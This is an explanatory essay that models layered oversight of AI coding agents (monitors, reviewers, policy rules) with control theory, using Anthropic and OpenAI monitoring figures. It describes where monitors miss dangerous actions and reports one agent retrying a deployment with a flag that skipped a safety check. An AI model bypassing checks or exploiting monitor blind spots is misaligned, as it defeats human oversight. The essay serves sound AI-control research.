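# Stability conditions for stacked layers of AI systems overseeing other AI systems

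## Agents, monitors, reviewers and rules as a feedback system

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing code, running commands, moving files and calling other services. Most companies that use agents monitor them. A second AI model reviews what the agent does, people review what that model flags, and written rules determine what it should flag. Each of these parts is a layer of an oversight system, and mistakes occur in every layer.

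The layers send their results to one another, so mistakes spread between them. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, studies whether such errors die out or build up. *Physical AI* (2026) recounts that one of its founding texts, Norbert Wiener's 1948 work on cybernetics, dealt with systems "whose actions affect the conditions they subsequently observe". Agents and their overseers fit that description. Two later results, input-to-state stability for a single part and the small-gain theorem for connected parts, give conditions under which errors stay bounded. Applying either requires first defining the parts, what passes between them and what counts as an error.

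### A coding pipeline, signal by signal

Suppose a company's engineers hand work to coding agents. An agent proposes an action, such as deleting old code branches. A monitor, an AI model or classifier that checks the agent's actions, gives the proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. The action runs if its score is below a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor blocks the action, tells the agent why, and sends the case to a human reviewer (escalation). The reviewer upholds the block or clears the action, then records the outcome in an incident log. Every few weeks, the company goes through the log and revises the policy rule that sets the threshold.

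| Signal | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Agent | Monitor | Seconds |
| Pass, or block with a reason | Monitor | Agent | Seconds |
| Flagged case | Monitor | Reviewers | Minutes to hours |
| Ruling on the case | Reviewers | Monitor and agent | Hours |
| Log of real incidents and false alarms | Reviewers | Policy rule | Weeks |
| Flagging threshold | Policy rule | Monitor | Weeks |

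Most of this system already exists in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its monitor. Harmless operations such as reading a file skip the check. Riskier ones go to a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one stopped. Together, the two stages blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user asked for. A refusal goes back to the agent with a reason, and after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to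 a person. The main differences are that this person is usually the user and not a separate reviewer, and that the monitor gives a yes or no instead of a score.

OpenAI checks its internal coding agents after the fact. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that in five months OpenAI's monitor processed tens of millions of agent sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, which were sent to people. Many of those alerts came from OpenAI's own testers. At that severity, people read at most about one session in ten thousand. An incident log that draws mainly on such cases contains little beyond what the monitor flagged.

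### Chains and loops

If higher layers send no feedback to lower ones, the layers form a chain. For example, the agent makes an error, the monitor misses it, and the reviewer never learns of it. Errors in a chain pass upward and can do harm at each layer, but they cannot return to where they started. For any single action, checking after the fact comes close to this arrangement. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed a typical coding-agent deployment from public documents and noted that the monitor's score may reach the reviewer only after the new code has been added.

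In a loop, a layer's output eventually returns to it as input, so mistakes in one round can cause more mistakes in the next. If 100 mistakes lead to 50 in the next round, then 25, and so on, the total never exceeds 200. If 100 mistakes lead to 110, then 121, and so on, the total grows without limit. The loop gain is the ratio of mistakes in one round to those in the round before, which is 0.5 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

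In the coding pipeline, each cycle of the feedback loop between agent and monitor takes seconds. After a refusal, the agent usually finds a safer route. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, however, a deployment command failed a safety check and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped the check. The limits of three and twenty refusals are meant for an agent that keeps trying despite being refused.

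The monitor and reviewers form a slower loop that runs over hours. The monitor sends flagged actions to the reviewers, whose rulings affect what it later allows. This loop can fail unnoticed. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had detected the danger in most cases but was wrong about whether the user had consented. Sometimes it treated an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

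The slowest loop runs from the reviewers through the policy rule to the monitor and takes weeks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one full cycle of something like it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks meant to get past the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the code it was protecting, along with rules on handling data. When Apollo tested again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%. It is hard to tell from outside how other companies run this loop. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published frameworks were fairly detailed on access controls, sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but could not find who writes and updates the policies behind them. They add that companies may well have people doing this without having said so.

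### State, error, disturbance and feedback

The state of a system is what one needs to know about it now to predict what it will do next. For the pipeline, this includes the threshold in force and the number of cases waiting for review. The error of a layer is a number that measures how far its behaviour is from what it should be. For the monitor, this can be the share of dangerous actions it lets through. A disturbance is an outside influence that increases an error. In an example from Carlucci and colleagues, the company upgrades the agents' underlying model overnight, but the monitor is still tuned to the old one.

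Feedback is negative when it works against a deviation and positive when it adds to one. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which surveys cybernetics for AI agents, gives the simplest correcting rule as

u = K(r − y)

where r is the target, y the measured value, u the correction and K a constant that sets how hard to push. Say the company wants a miss rate of 5%, measures 9%, and sets K at 2. Then u is 2 × (0.05 − 0.09) = −0.08, and a threshold of 0.70 comes down to 0.62. The monitor flags more and misses less. That is negative feedback.

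The feedback is positive if the company takes a short incident log as good news and raises the monitor's flagging threshold. The monitor then flags less, the log gets shorter, and the company raises the threshold again. Carlucci and colleagues expect something similar over weeks and months, as staff remove monitoring rules that have not recently caught anything real.

According to *Physical AI*, negative feedback does not guarantee stability, since a correction in the right direction can still destabilize a loop if it arrives late or is too strong.

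### Settling, staying safe and being right

People who call an oversight system stable may mean that its error settles after a disturbance, that its error stays out of some dangerous range, or that the system ends up doing the right thing. Control theorists use the word for the first property. The second is safety and the third is correctness, and a pipeline can have any of the three without the others.

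A stable pipeline is not necessarily safe, and an unstable one is not necessarily unsafe. Suppose a model upgrade raises the monitor's miss rate from 5% to 40%, and the rate returns to 5% within two days. The pipeline is stable because it recovered, but it was not safe if one of the missed actions wiped a production database. In another pipeline, the miss rate might swing between 4% and 8% every month as the company tightens the threshold and then relaxes it. That pipeline never settles, but it stays safe if any miss rate under 10% is tolerable.

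The literature sometimes treats the two as the same. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing agents in large companies, defines stability through a quantity that is positive whenever the agent is outside a certified safe zone, and requires the loop to keep reducing it. This is a condition for returning to the zone, and it doesn't determine where in the zone the agent ends up or whether the zone was drawn correctly.

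Correctness is the easiest of the three to lose without noticing. In an invented example, the agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a week. Sixty are crude deletions, most of which the monitor detects. In the other forty, the agent uses a password it found, and the monitor scores these as harmless. The company raises the threshold when more than one flag in ten is a false alarm and lowers it when fewer are. After some weeks the pipeline reaches a fixed point, a state it then stays in, with 60 flags a week, 54 real and 6 false. If someone changes the threshold slightly, the pipeline returns to this state. The fixed point is a bad one because the monitor misses 46 of the 100 dangerous actions, and none of these appear in the log, which contains only flagged cases.

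Carlucci and colleagues describe a less artificial version. Agents write code, reviewers accept it, and the agents then read the accepted code as context for their next task. Over months the tests and documentation come to reflect the agents' judgement, so any steady bias they have ends up in the tests that should catch it. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and present this as something for companies to look for, not something they observed. The mechanism is quite believable because it doesn't require any agent or reviewer to fail at their job.

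The solution is an outside check, which tests a layer against evidence that the other layers did not produce. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) analyzes a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chats for threats. Staff sample both flagged and unflagged messages, and compare the agent's flags with information from other sources. In the invented pipeline above, even a small sample of unflagged actions would soon reveal the stolen passwords.

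Anthropic ran a different kind of outside check on human approval. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission requests they see, but that rate can't measure how well they catch dangerous ones, because it could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless or that hardly anyone reads them. So a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

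### Proposals to treat oversight as feedback control

*Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* argues for feedback by comparing recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves, to a rocket's flight to Mars. A little turbulence on the way up becomes an error of millions of kilometres, so the rocket has to measure its drift and correct it. The essay argues that developers should likewise test an AI after each round of training and correct what has shifted, pausing the process if the tests need more time, rather than try to give it exactly the right values once and hope they survive every later round. This requires sensors (evaluations and tools for reading a model's internals), actuators (such as further training) and a set-point, which is the target for the corrections.

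A commenter replied that nobody can reliably tell how far a model is from such a set-point, and that anyone who could would simply adjust the model until the distance was zero, without needing control theory. The first objection seems right about anything as vague as good values, but it is weaker for the coding pipeline, where planted commands with known answers give at least a rough estimate of how much the monitor misses. The second objection doesn't apply to the pipeline, because a company that knows the miss rate still doesn't know which threshold would fix it without overloading the reviewers.

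*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) starts from the layers and proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten levels, from computer hardware to social governance. Each level has its own state, measurable signals and means of intervention. Changes at lower levels affect higher ones, and correcting a problem found near the top requires changes lower down, perhaps as far as the training data. Perrier suggests describing what one level passes to the next by guaranteed gains, which the small-gain theorem requires. The worked example is only a toy linear model of training with random noise and a single safety score computed from the model's weights. Perrier answers the objection that real models have billions of parameters and behave nothing like this by arguing that control theory has methods for uncertain systems and that approximate models can still yield useful bounds. That may be so, but the toy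 example does not test it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, focus more on the people doing the overseeing. They divide oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers, each running the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on the spot, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The slower layers may work with data from days or weeks, much as the policy rule does in the coding pipeline. When the group applied its framework to hiring, it found, without using mathematics, that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other.

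Telukunta and colleagues apply control theory to agents more directly, treating an agent's task as the set-point, its guardrails as the feedback and its evaluations as the observations. For groups of agents, they want each failure to cause fewer than one further failure on average. They also sorted published accounts of agent failures and found that 82% involved more than one of the four layers in their scheme. This is a decent reason to study the connections between layers, though a count of incidents cannot show whether errors shrink or grow as they go around the feedback loop.

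The newest of these proposals, *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), treats a generative model itself as a set of nested loops, the outermost and slowest being its exchanges with the world. A controller in that outer loop sees only the model's outputs and can act only through its inputs, which is roughly the position of a monitor or reviewer. *Controllable AI* describes its framework as a starting point and says that every controller in it was designed and evaluated for one loop at a time, so how several would behave together is still an open question.

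In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation. They use "oversight" for policy and governance, and for measures that come afterwards. Under these definitions, the monitor's block is control, while reviewing the log and revising the rule are oversight. They also point out that the label depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of a production line is part of the line's control if the line is defined to include the inspector, and an overseer otherwise. The choice doesn't affect a stability calculation, because the signals and delays are the same. Their point that oversight can prevent harm only through some form of control is more useful here. If a reviewer's reports never change a threshold or stop an agent, the reviewer receives information from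 the system but feeds nothing back into it, whatever their place on the organisation chart.

So far these proposals supply only a vocabulary. To claim that a particular pipeline is stable, one needs to measure each layer's error over time, how much that error rises when a neighbouring layer gets worse, and how long corrections take. The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported is one layer's error at one moment. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%, and it doesn't show how the monitor would perform if the agents became more reckless or the people above it more careless.

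## When a single layer is stable

A stability claim about a layer relates its initial error, the error it receives from other layers, and its recovery time. For the simplest kind of layer, this relation takes one line of arithmetic.

### A monitor that loses its mistakes, and one that keeps them

Suppose the monitor in the coding pipeline keeps a list of exceptions, which are actions it lets through because a reviewer once cleared something similar. Some of these exceptions are wrong and let dangerous actions through. Let x(t) be the number of wrong exceptions on the list in week t, and let u be the number of wrong rulings that the reviewers make each week. One wrong ruling in ten adds a wrong exception to the list. Every week the company also goes through the list, and finds and deletes a fifth of the wrong exceptions. Then

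x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.1 u

Here x is the monitor's error and u is the error that the reviewers pass to it. Suppose the reviewers make 40 wrong rulings a week. If the list starts with 100 wrong exceptions, the count falls on average to 84, 71 and 61 in the first three weeks, and is about 21 after twenty weeks. If the list starts empty, the count rises on average to 4, 7 and 10, and approaches 20. At 20, the company deletes four wrong exceptions a week and the reviewers add four. For any u, the count settles where x = 0.8x + 0.1u, which gives x = 0.5u.

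The gain of this layer is therefore 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so each additional wrong ruling per week adds half a wrong exception to the lasting total. Tracking a single wrong ruling gives the same number. It adds 0.1 of an exception on average, of which 0.08 remains after one week, 0.064 after two, and so on, and these amounts, including the initial 0.1, add up to 0.5. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (Sontag, 2021) gives the corresponding formula for any stable linear system, which sums what remains of an input's effect at each later time.

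If the reviewers' share of the equation stays at 0.1, the gain depends entirely on how fast the company clears out the list:

| Share of wrong exceptions surviving each week | Gain | Time for an old error to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 week |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 weeks |
| 0.95 | 2 | 14 weeks |
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 weeks |
| 1 | None | Never |

In the last row, nobody deletes anything. The equation becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u, so x(t) = x(0) + 0.1ut. Forty wrong rulings a week add four wrong exceptions a week, or 208 a year, without limit. Fewer wrong rulings would only slow the growth, and even if the reviewers became perfect, the old exceptions would stay. A layer that keeps its errors until someone removes them is not input-to-state stable, however few errors come in.

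Such a layer is easy to build by accident, since any list of permissions without expiry dates works this way. It is also hard to spot early. Starting from an empty list, the monitor with weekly deletions has about 12 wrong exceptions after four weeks, and the one without them has 16. Real counts vary from week to week, so that difference could easily go unnoticed.

### The general definition

Real layers need not respond in proportion to what goes into them. Doubling the number of wrong rulings might triple the number of wrong exceptions. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag (1989), in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization*, introduced a notion of stability that allows for this, now known as input-to-state stability (ISS). A system is ISS if there are two functions, β and γ, such that

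|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|u|)

for every starting state, every bounded input and every later time t. The bars denote size, and sup|u| is the largest size that the input ever reaches. Sontag's setting was differential equations, in which time runs continuously. *Input-to-state stability for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2002) treats systems that move in steps, like the weekly equation above.

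The β term bounds how much of the starting error remains. It is a class KL function, which means that at any fixed time it increases with the starting error and is zero when the starting error is zero. For any fixed starting error, it shrinks to zero over time. For the monitor with weekly deletions, β is 0.8^t × |x(0)|.

β can also be larger than the starting error for a while. If the company retrains the monitor after a bad upgrade, its error might grow by half in the first week before it falls. A β of 2 × 0.8^t × |x(0)| would permit that, since after one week it allows 1.6 times the starting error. Geiselhart and Wirth (2014), in *Relaxed ISS Small-Gain Theorems for Discrete-Time Systems*, call a system exponentially ISS when β has this form, a constant times a power of some number below 1.

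The γ term bounds the lasting error. The function γ belongs to class K, the continuous functions that start at zero and always increase. An input of zero therefore leaves no lasting error, and a small enough input makes the lasting error as small as desired. For the monitor, the γ term is 0.5 × sup|u|. In general, "gain" means the function γ, but when γ is a straight line, as it is here, the gain can be given as a single number, 0.5.

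The bound holds from any starting time, so one terrible week does not count for good, even though the bound uses the largest input ever. Suppose the reviewers make 400 wrong rulings in one week and then return to 40. If we restart the clock after that week, the extra wrong exceptions become part of a new starting error, which β then removes. *The ISS framework for time-delay systems* (2022) describes this as fading memory, in which recent inputs matter more than old ones.

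Using curves rather than fixed multiples keeps the choice of scale from deciding whether a system counts as stable. *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, by Sontag, starts from the linear bound, changes the scales used to measure state and input, and arrives at β and γ. For example, the company might worry about pairs of wrong exceptions that are dangerous together, and so track x² instead of x. At 40 wrong rulings a week, x² settles at 400, and at 80 it settles at 1,600. No fixed multiple of u bounds x² for every u, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

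Sontag explains that the ISS approach is concerned with whether the gains exist, not with their exact values. A monitor that keeps 99% of its wrong exceptions each week is ISS, and so is one that keeps half, but the first has a gain fifty times as large. For anyone running a pipeline, ISS is a fairly weak requirement, and the size of the gain is usually more useful to know.

### Proving it with a Lyapunov function

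Checking the definition directly would mean following the error from every possible start under every possible sequence of inputs. A Lyapunov function, which takes its name from the nineteenth-century mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, avoids this. It assigns one number V to each state. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit as the error does. It is an ISS Lyapunov function, in the step-by-step version that Geiselhart and Wirth use, if

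V(next state) ≤ ρ(V(current state)) + σ(|u|)

where σ is of class K and ρ makes its argument smaller, by an amount that grows without limit as V does. In words, V falls at every step except for what the input adds. For the monitor, V can simply be |x|, because next week's error is at most 0.8|x| + 0.1|u|.

One inequality about a single step is enough to prove ISS for all time. Sontag's argument for continuous time compares the error with the input, and it works for the monitor too. Let U be the most wrong rulings that the reviewers make in any week. If x is above U, then 0.1u is less than 0.1x, so next week's count is below 0.9x. If x is U or less, next week's count is at most 0.8U + 0.1U = 0.9U. So the count falls by at least a tenth each week until it is at most U, and it never exceeds U after that. This proves ISS with a gain of 1, which is a crude estimate because the true gain is 0.5.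 But the argument doesn't require solving the equation, and it also works when ρ and σ are curves.

The converse also holds. Mironchenko (2024), in an overview of the theory, cites a 1995 theorem by Sontag and Yuan Wang that a system is ISS if and only if it has an ISS Lyapunov function. However, there is no general method for finding one for nonlinear systems, and Mironchenko writes that constructing one directly is rarely feasible for large systems. Failing to find a Lyapunov function is therefore weak evidence that a layer is unstable.

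Geiselhart and Wirth make the search for V easier by letting V rise for a while, as long as it has fallen after some fixed number of steps, again apart from what the input adds. This suits a company that clears its exception list once a month, so that the count rises for three weeks and drops in the fourth. They also show that for an exponentially ISS system, the size of the error always works as V if the number of steps is large enough. A company could therefore compare its error count with the count a month or a quarter earlier instead of searching for another function. This comparison gives evidence but not proof, because it covers only the starting errors and inputs that occurred.

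### Settling when left alone is not enough

One might expect a layer that always recovers when nothing disturbs it to cope with at least a modest disturbance. For linear systems this is right, as Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, points out, but it fails in general. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives the example

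x' = −x + (x² + 1)u

where x' is the rate at which x changes. With u = 0, this is x' = −x, and x dies away. With u = 1, it is x' = x² − x + 1. The right-hand side is never below 0.75, so x keeps rising, and the square makes it rise faster and faster until it becomes infinite in a finite time.

The error can grow without limit even when the disturbance fades to zero. For example, if the disturbance is u = 1/√(2t + 2) and the error x starts at √2, you can check by substitution that x = √(2t + 2) solves the equation.

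In practice, a fading disturbance often comes from another layer that is recovering from its own error. Mironchenko shows what can go wrong with two parts:

x1' = −x1 + x2·x1²

x2' = −x2

Each part settles when left alone. Without x2, the equation for x1 is x1' = −x1, and x2 has no input and always decays. But the combined system can grow without bound if x1 and x2 both start large enough.

Take x1 = 1 and x2 = 4 at the start. Then x2 = 4e^(−t). To solve for x1, let y = 1/x1, so that x1 becomes infinite when y reaches zero. Since y' = −x1'/x1², the equation for x1 turns into

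y' = y − x2 = y − 4e^(−t)

This is linear, and its solution with y(0) = 1 is y = 2e^(−t) − e^t. It reaches zero when e^(2t) = 2, at t = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35. By then x2 has fallen from 4 to about 2.8, so it was recovering the whole time, but too slowly. No real layer reaches an infinite error, so the equation stops describing the layer at some point, but the layer stops being useful well before then.

The same calculation for other starting points shows that x1 becomes infinite whenever the product of the two starting values is greater than 2. From (1, 1), the product is 1, and both errors shrink to zero.

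The squared term has a plausible source. Let x1 be the monitor's wrong exceptions and x2 the reviewers' error, and suppose that reviewers who are making more errors than usual justify new exceptions by combining two already on the list. Ten exceptions make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so the supply of bad precedents grows roughly with the square of the list's length. A company that tests the monitor with flawless rulings has set x2 to zero and will see x1 decay. If it tests the reviewers on their own, it will see x2 decay. The pipeline can still fail when both layers pass these separate tests. It would also pass a joint test that starts from (1, 1), so joint testing certifies little beyond the sizes of error that someone actually tried.

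The separate tests don't measure how x1 responds to x2. The problem arises even though x1 doesn't feed back into x2. It would not have arisen if x1 had been ISS with x2 as its input, because a chain of ISS systems is itself ISS, as Sontag notes. (Loops need a further condition on the size of the gains.) A theorem by Sontag and Wang, which Sontag summarizes, suggests a better test. A system is ISS exactly when it is stable without inputs and, with inputs, its error eventually falls below a limit that depends only on the size of the input. So besides leaving a layer alone to see whether it settles, one should feed it steady errors of several sizes and see where it ends up.

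There is some good news for designers. In an example from Sontag's lecture, a controller stabilizes a system when undisturbed, but noise in the control signal can still make the state explode. Adding one more correcting term gives

x' = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d

where d is the noise. This is ISS, since for large x the x³ outgrows the x². Sontag states a general theorem along these lines: for a broad class of systems, if some feedback stabilizes the system without noise, then a redesigned feedback makes it ISS against noise in the control signal. The redesign works here because the correction grows faster than the damage.

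### Local ISS: stable for small errors

A company can correct only so much, because the people who do the correcting have limited hours. Sontag gives x' = −arctan x + u as an example of a system that isn't input-to-state stable (ISS). Without the input u, the error x always settles to zero. But the correction, arctan x, never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, so a steady input of 2 makes the error grow without limit.

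The pipeline's version is a cap on deletions. Suppose the staff still delete a fifth of the wrong exceptions each week, but never have time for more than ten. With 40 wrong rulings a week, the list gains four wrong exceptions a week and settles at 20, as before. With 150 wrong rulings a week, the list gains 15 and loses at most ten, so it grows by at least five a week. The monitor looks the same in both cases until deletions reach the cap.

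The original bound still holds within certain limits, though. If the list starts with no more than 50 wrong exceptions and the reviewers make no more than 100 wrong rulings a week, the staff never need to delete more than ten exceptions, and the gain is 0.5. This is local ISS, in which the ISS bound holds only for starting errors and inputs below given limits. A Lyapunov function can prove this weaker property too. According to *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional control systems* (2012), the inequality need only hold within such limits, and removing both limits gives ordinary ISS.

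Local ISS is a weak requirement. *The ISS framework for time-delay systems* gives a theorem, for systems that may include delays, that a system is locally ISS exactly when it is asymptotically stable without inputs, meaning that small errors stay small and die out. Mironchenko's x1 is locally ISS. If x2 is held at 0.5, any x1 below 2 shrinks and any x1 above 2 grows. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the limits, which is most of what we need to know about an oversight system. A monitor that tolerates 100 wrong rulings a week and one that tolerates three are both locally ISS.

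### Practical ISS: an error that never vanishes

Under the ISS bound, a layer that receives no errors must eventually have none of its own. Few monitors would meet that standard. After Anthropic improved its classifier, for instance, it still missed 7% of the attacks in Apollo's second test. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, introduced a weaker property, input-to-state practical stability, which adds a constant c to the bound:

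|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|u|) + c

Mironchenko (2017), in *Criteria for input-to-state practical stability*, explains that full ISS sometimes takes too many resources to achieve and is sometimes impossible, as in quantized control, where signals can take only certain values. A flagging threshold that the company can move only in steps of 0.05 has the same problem. If the right setting is 0.62, the company can get no closer than 0.60, so some error remains however often it revises the rule.

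In the exception list, the constant could come from the agents. Suppose they keep finding new commands that old, once harmless exceptions let through, and this makes two more exceptions wrong each week even if every ruling is right. If the staff have no cap on deletions, the equation becomes x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1u + 2, and the count settles at 0.5u + 10. The gain is still 0.5, but the list never stays below ten wrong exceptions for long.

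If we count only the wrong exceptions beyond the usual ten, so that z = x − 10, then z(t+1) = 0.8z(t) + 0.1u, which is the equation from the beginning. Mironchenko proves a general version of this. If a system responds smoothly enough to changes in its starting state, it is practically ISS exactly when it is ISS relative to some bounded set of states, with error measured as the distance from that set. But a dashboard that shows z would read zero while the usual ten wrong exceptions were still on the list, letting dangerous actions through.

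The constant c can also be so large that the property means nothing. A miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so every monitor, even one that approves everything, is practically ISS in its miss rate with c = 100%. Anyone who claims that a monitor is practically stable should therefore give both c and the corresponding γ.

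## The small-gain condition for connected layers

The calculations for a single monitor took the reviewers' wrong rulings as given. In a real pipeline, the reviewers depend on the monitor, because they see what it already allows and treat some of it as precedent. A wrong exception on the monitor's list then causes wrong rulings, which add more wrong exceptions. Through this loop, two layers that are each input-to-state stable (ISS) can drive each other's errors up without limit. The small-gain theorem gives a condition under which the errors stay bounded.

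In 1966 George Zames proved the original small-gain theorem, that two stable systems in a feedback loop remain stable if the product of their gains, each a single number, is below 1. Jiang, Teel and Praly extended the result in 1994 to pairs of ISS systems, whose gains can be curves. The same paper introduced practical stability. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005; journal publication 2007) then extended the theorem to any number of systems connected in any pattern.

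### Two layers in one loop

Mironchenko gives the two-system theorem in roughly this form. Suppose that two layers with errors x1 and x2 satisfy

|x1(t)| ≤ β1(|x1(0)|, t) + γ12(sup|x2|) + γ1(sup|u|)

|x2(t)| ≤ β2(|x2(0)|, t) + γ21(sup|x1|) + γ2(sup|u|)

where u is a disturbance from outside and γ12 is the gain from layer 2 to layer 1. (Mironchenko's printed second line repeats β1 and γ12, which is a slip.) Suppose also that there is a class K function ρ, growing without limit, such that for every r > 0

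(id + ρ)(γ12((id + ρ)(γ21(r)))) < r

Then the two layers together are ISS. The function id + ρ turns any number r into r + ρ(r), which adds a safety margin. The condition requires that an error sent once around the loop, and enlarged a little at each layer, comes back smaller than it started. For gains that are fixed multiples, Dashkovskiy and colleagues show that the condition reduces to γ12 × γ21 < 1, since a product below 1 always leaves room for a small margin.

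The proof substitutes one bound into the other. Write a and b for the two gains, S1 and S2 for the largest errors up to some time, B1 and B2 for the β terms at the start, and d1 and d2 for the disturbance terms. Then

S1 ≤ B1 + d1 + aS2

S2 ≤ B2 + d2 + bS1

and putting the second line into the first gives

S1 ≤ B1 + d1 + a(B2 + d2) + abS1

If ab is below 1, we can move the last term to the left and divide:

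S1 ≤ (B1 + d1 + a(B2 + d2)) / (1 − ab)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how much time has passed, so the errors stay bounded. The next step is to show that the effect of the starting errors fades. For this, Dashkovskiy and colleagues use an idea from the 1994 paper and treat t/2 as the new starting time. The errors at that moment are bounded, and β shrinks their effect towards zero between t/2 and t. B1 and B2 therefore drop out in the long run, and the lasting error of layer 1 is at most (d1 + ad2)/(1 − ab).

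In the coding pipeline, the monitor's gain from the reviewers was 0.5, so each extra wrong ruling per week led to half a lasting wrong exception. Suppose each wrong exception leads the reviewers to make 1.5 more wrong rulings a week. The loop gain is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If an outside disturbance adds one lasting wrong exception, the loop adds another 0.75, then 0.56, and so on, and the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. The separate gains depend on the units in which the company counts errors, but the loop gain doesn't, because the units cancel when the gains are multiplied.

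This pipeline is stable, yet it does much worse than the monitor on its own. Reviewers who would make 40 wrong rulings a week if the list were clean now make 40 + 1.5x, where x is the number of wrong exceptions. The monitor's weekly equation becomes

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1(40 + 1.5x(t)) = 0.95x(t) + 4

which settles at 80 wrong exceptions and 160 wrong rulings a week, instead of 20 and 40. Recovery is slower too. An old error now takes 14 weeks to halve instead of three, although the staff still delete a fifth of the wrong exceptions every week. With a reviewers' gain of 2, the loop gain would be exactly 1 and the equation would be x(t+1) = x(t) + 4, the same as for a list from which nobody deletes anything.

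The amplification can also push a layer out of the range in which its gain is valid. Suppose again that the staff have time for at most ten deletions a week. The monitor's gain of 0.5 then holds only while the list has no more than 50 wrong exceptions, but the connected pipeline would need 16 deletions a week to settle at 80. Starting from empty, the list passes 50 wrong exceptions in week 20. By then it gains more than 11 a week and loses ten, and it grows faster from there. During the first four months, the counts would be identical to those of a pipeline that settles.

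### Four layers and the gain matrix

With more layers, it helps to put the gains in a table called the gain matrix. Each row is the layer that receives an error, and each column is the layer the error comes from. The numbers below are invented.

| | From agents | From monitor | From reviewers | From policy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reviewers | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
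| Policy rule | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The 0.6, for example, means that one unit of lasting error in the monitor adds at most 0.6 to the agents' error, perhaps because the agents reuse whatever the monitor lets through. The matrix contains two loops. The short one runs from the monitor to the agents and back, with a loop gain of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The long one runs from the monitor through the reviewers and the policy rule and back to the monitor, with a loop gain of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504.

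Suppose a disturbance holds the monitor's error one unit higher than it would otherwise be. If every layer responds as strongly as its gains allow, the monitor's total error M satisfies

M = 1 + 0.30M + 0.504M

so M = 1/0.196 ≈ 5.1. The agents end up with an error of 3.1, the reviewers with 4.1 and the policy rule with 2.9.

To see whether errors die out in general, multiply the matrix by a list of the four errors, which gives the errors one pass later. One particular mix keeps its proportions: 0.65 for the agents, 1 for the monitor, 0.87 for the reviewers and 0.66 for the policy rule. Each pass shrinks all four numbers to about 92% of what they were. That factor, 0.92, is the spectral radius of the matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Dashkovskiy and colleagues prove that a network of ISS systems with linear gains is ISS if the spectral radius is below 1. Their proof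 adds up the effects of all passes,

I + Γ + Γ² + Γ³ + …

where Γ is the gain matrix and I stands for the original errors. With a spectral radius below 1, this sum is finite. It is the version for many layers of the 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + … above.

The mix can also be used to build a Lyapunov function for the whole network. If each layer has its own Lyapunov function, Dashkovskiy and colleagues divide each function by that layer's share of the mix and take the largest result. For the invented pipeline, the company could watch the largest of four numbers: the agents' error divided by 0.65, the monitor's by 1, the reviewers' by 0.87 and the rule's by 0.66. If the gains also hold for the Lyapunov functions, this largest number falls whenever it is large compared with the disturbances, even while some of the four errors are still rising.

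Now let the monitor become more sensitive to the agents' errors, and leave the other gains alone:

| Monitor's gain from agents | Short loop | Long loop | Spectral radius | Monitor's lasting error per unit of disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.504 | 0.92 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.504 | 0.97 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.504 | 0.99 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.504 | 1.04 | No limit |

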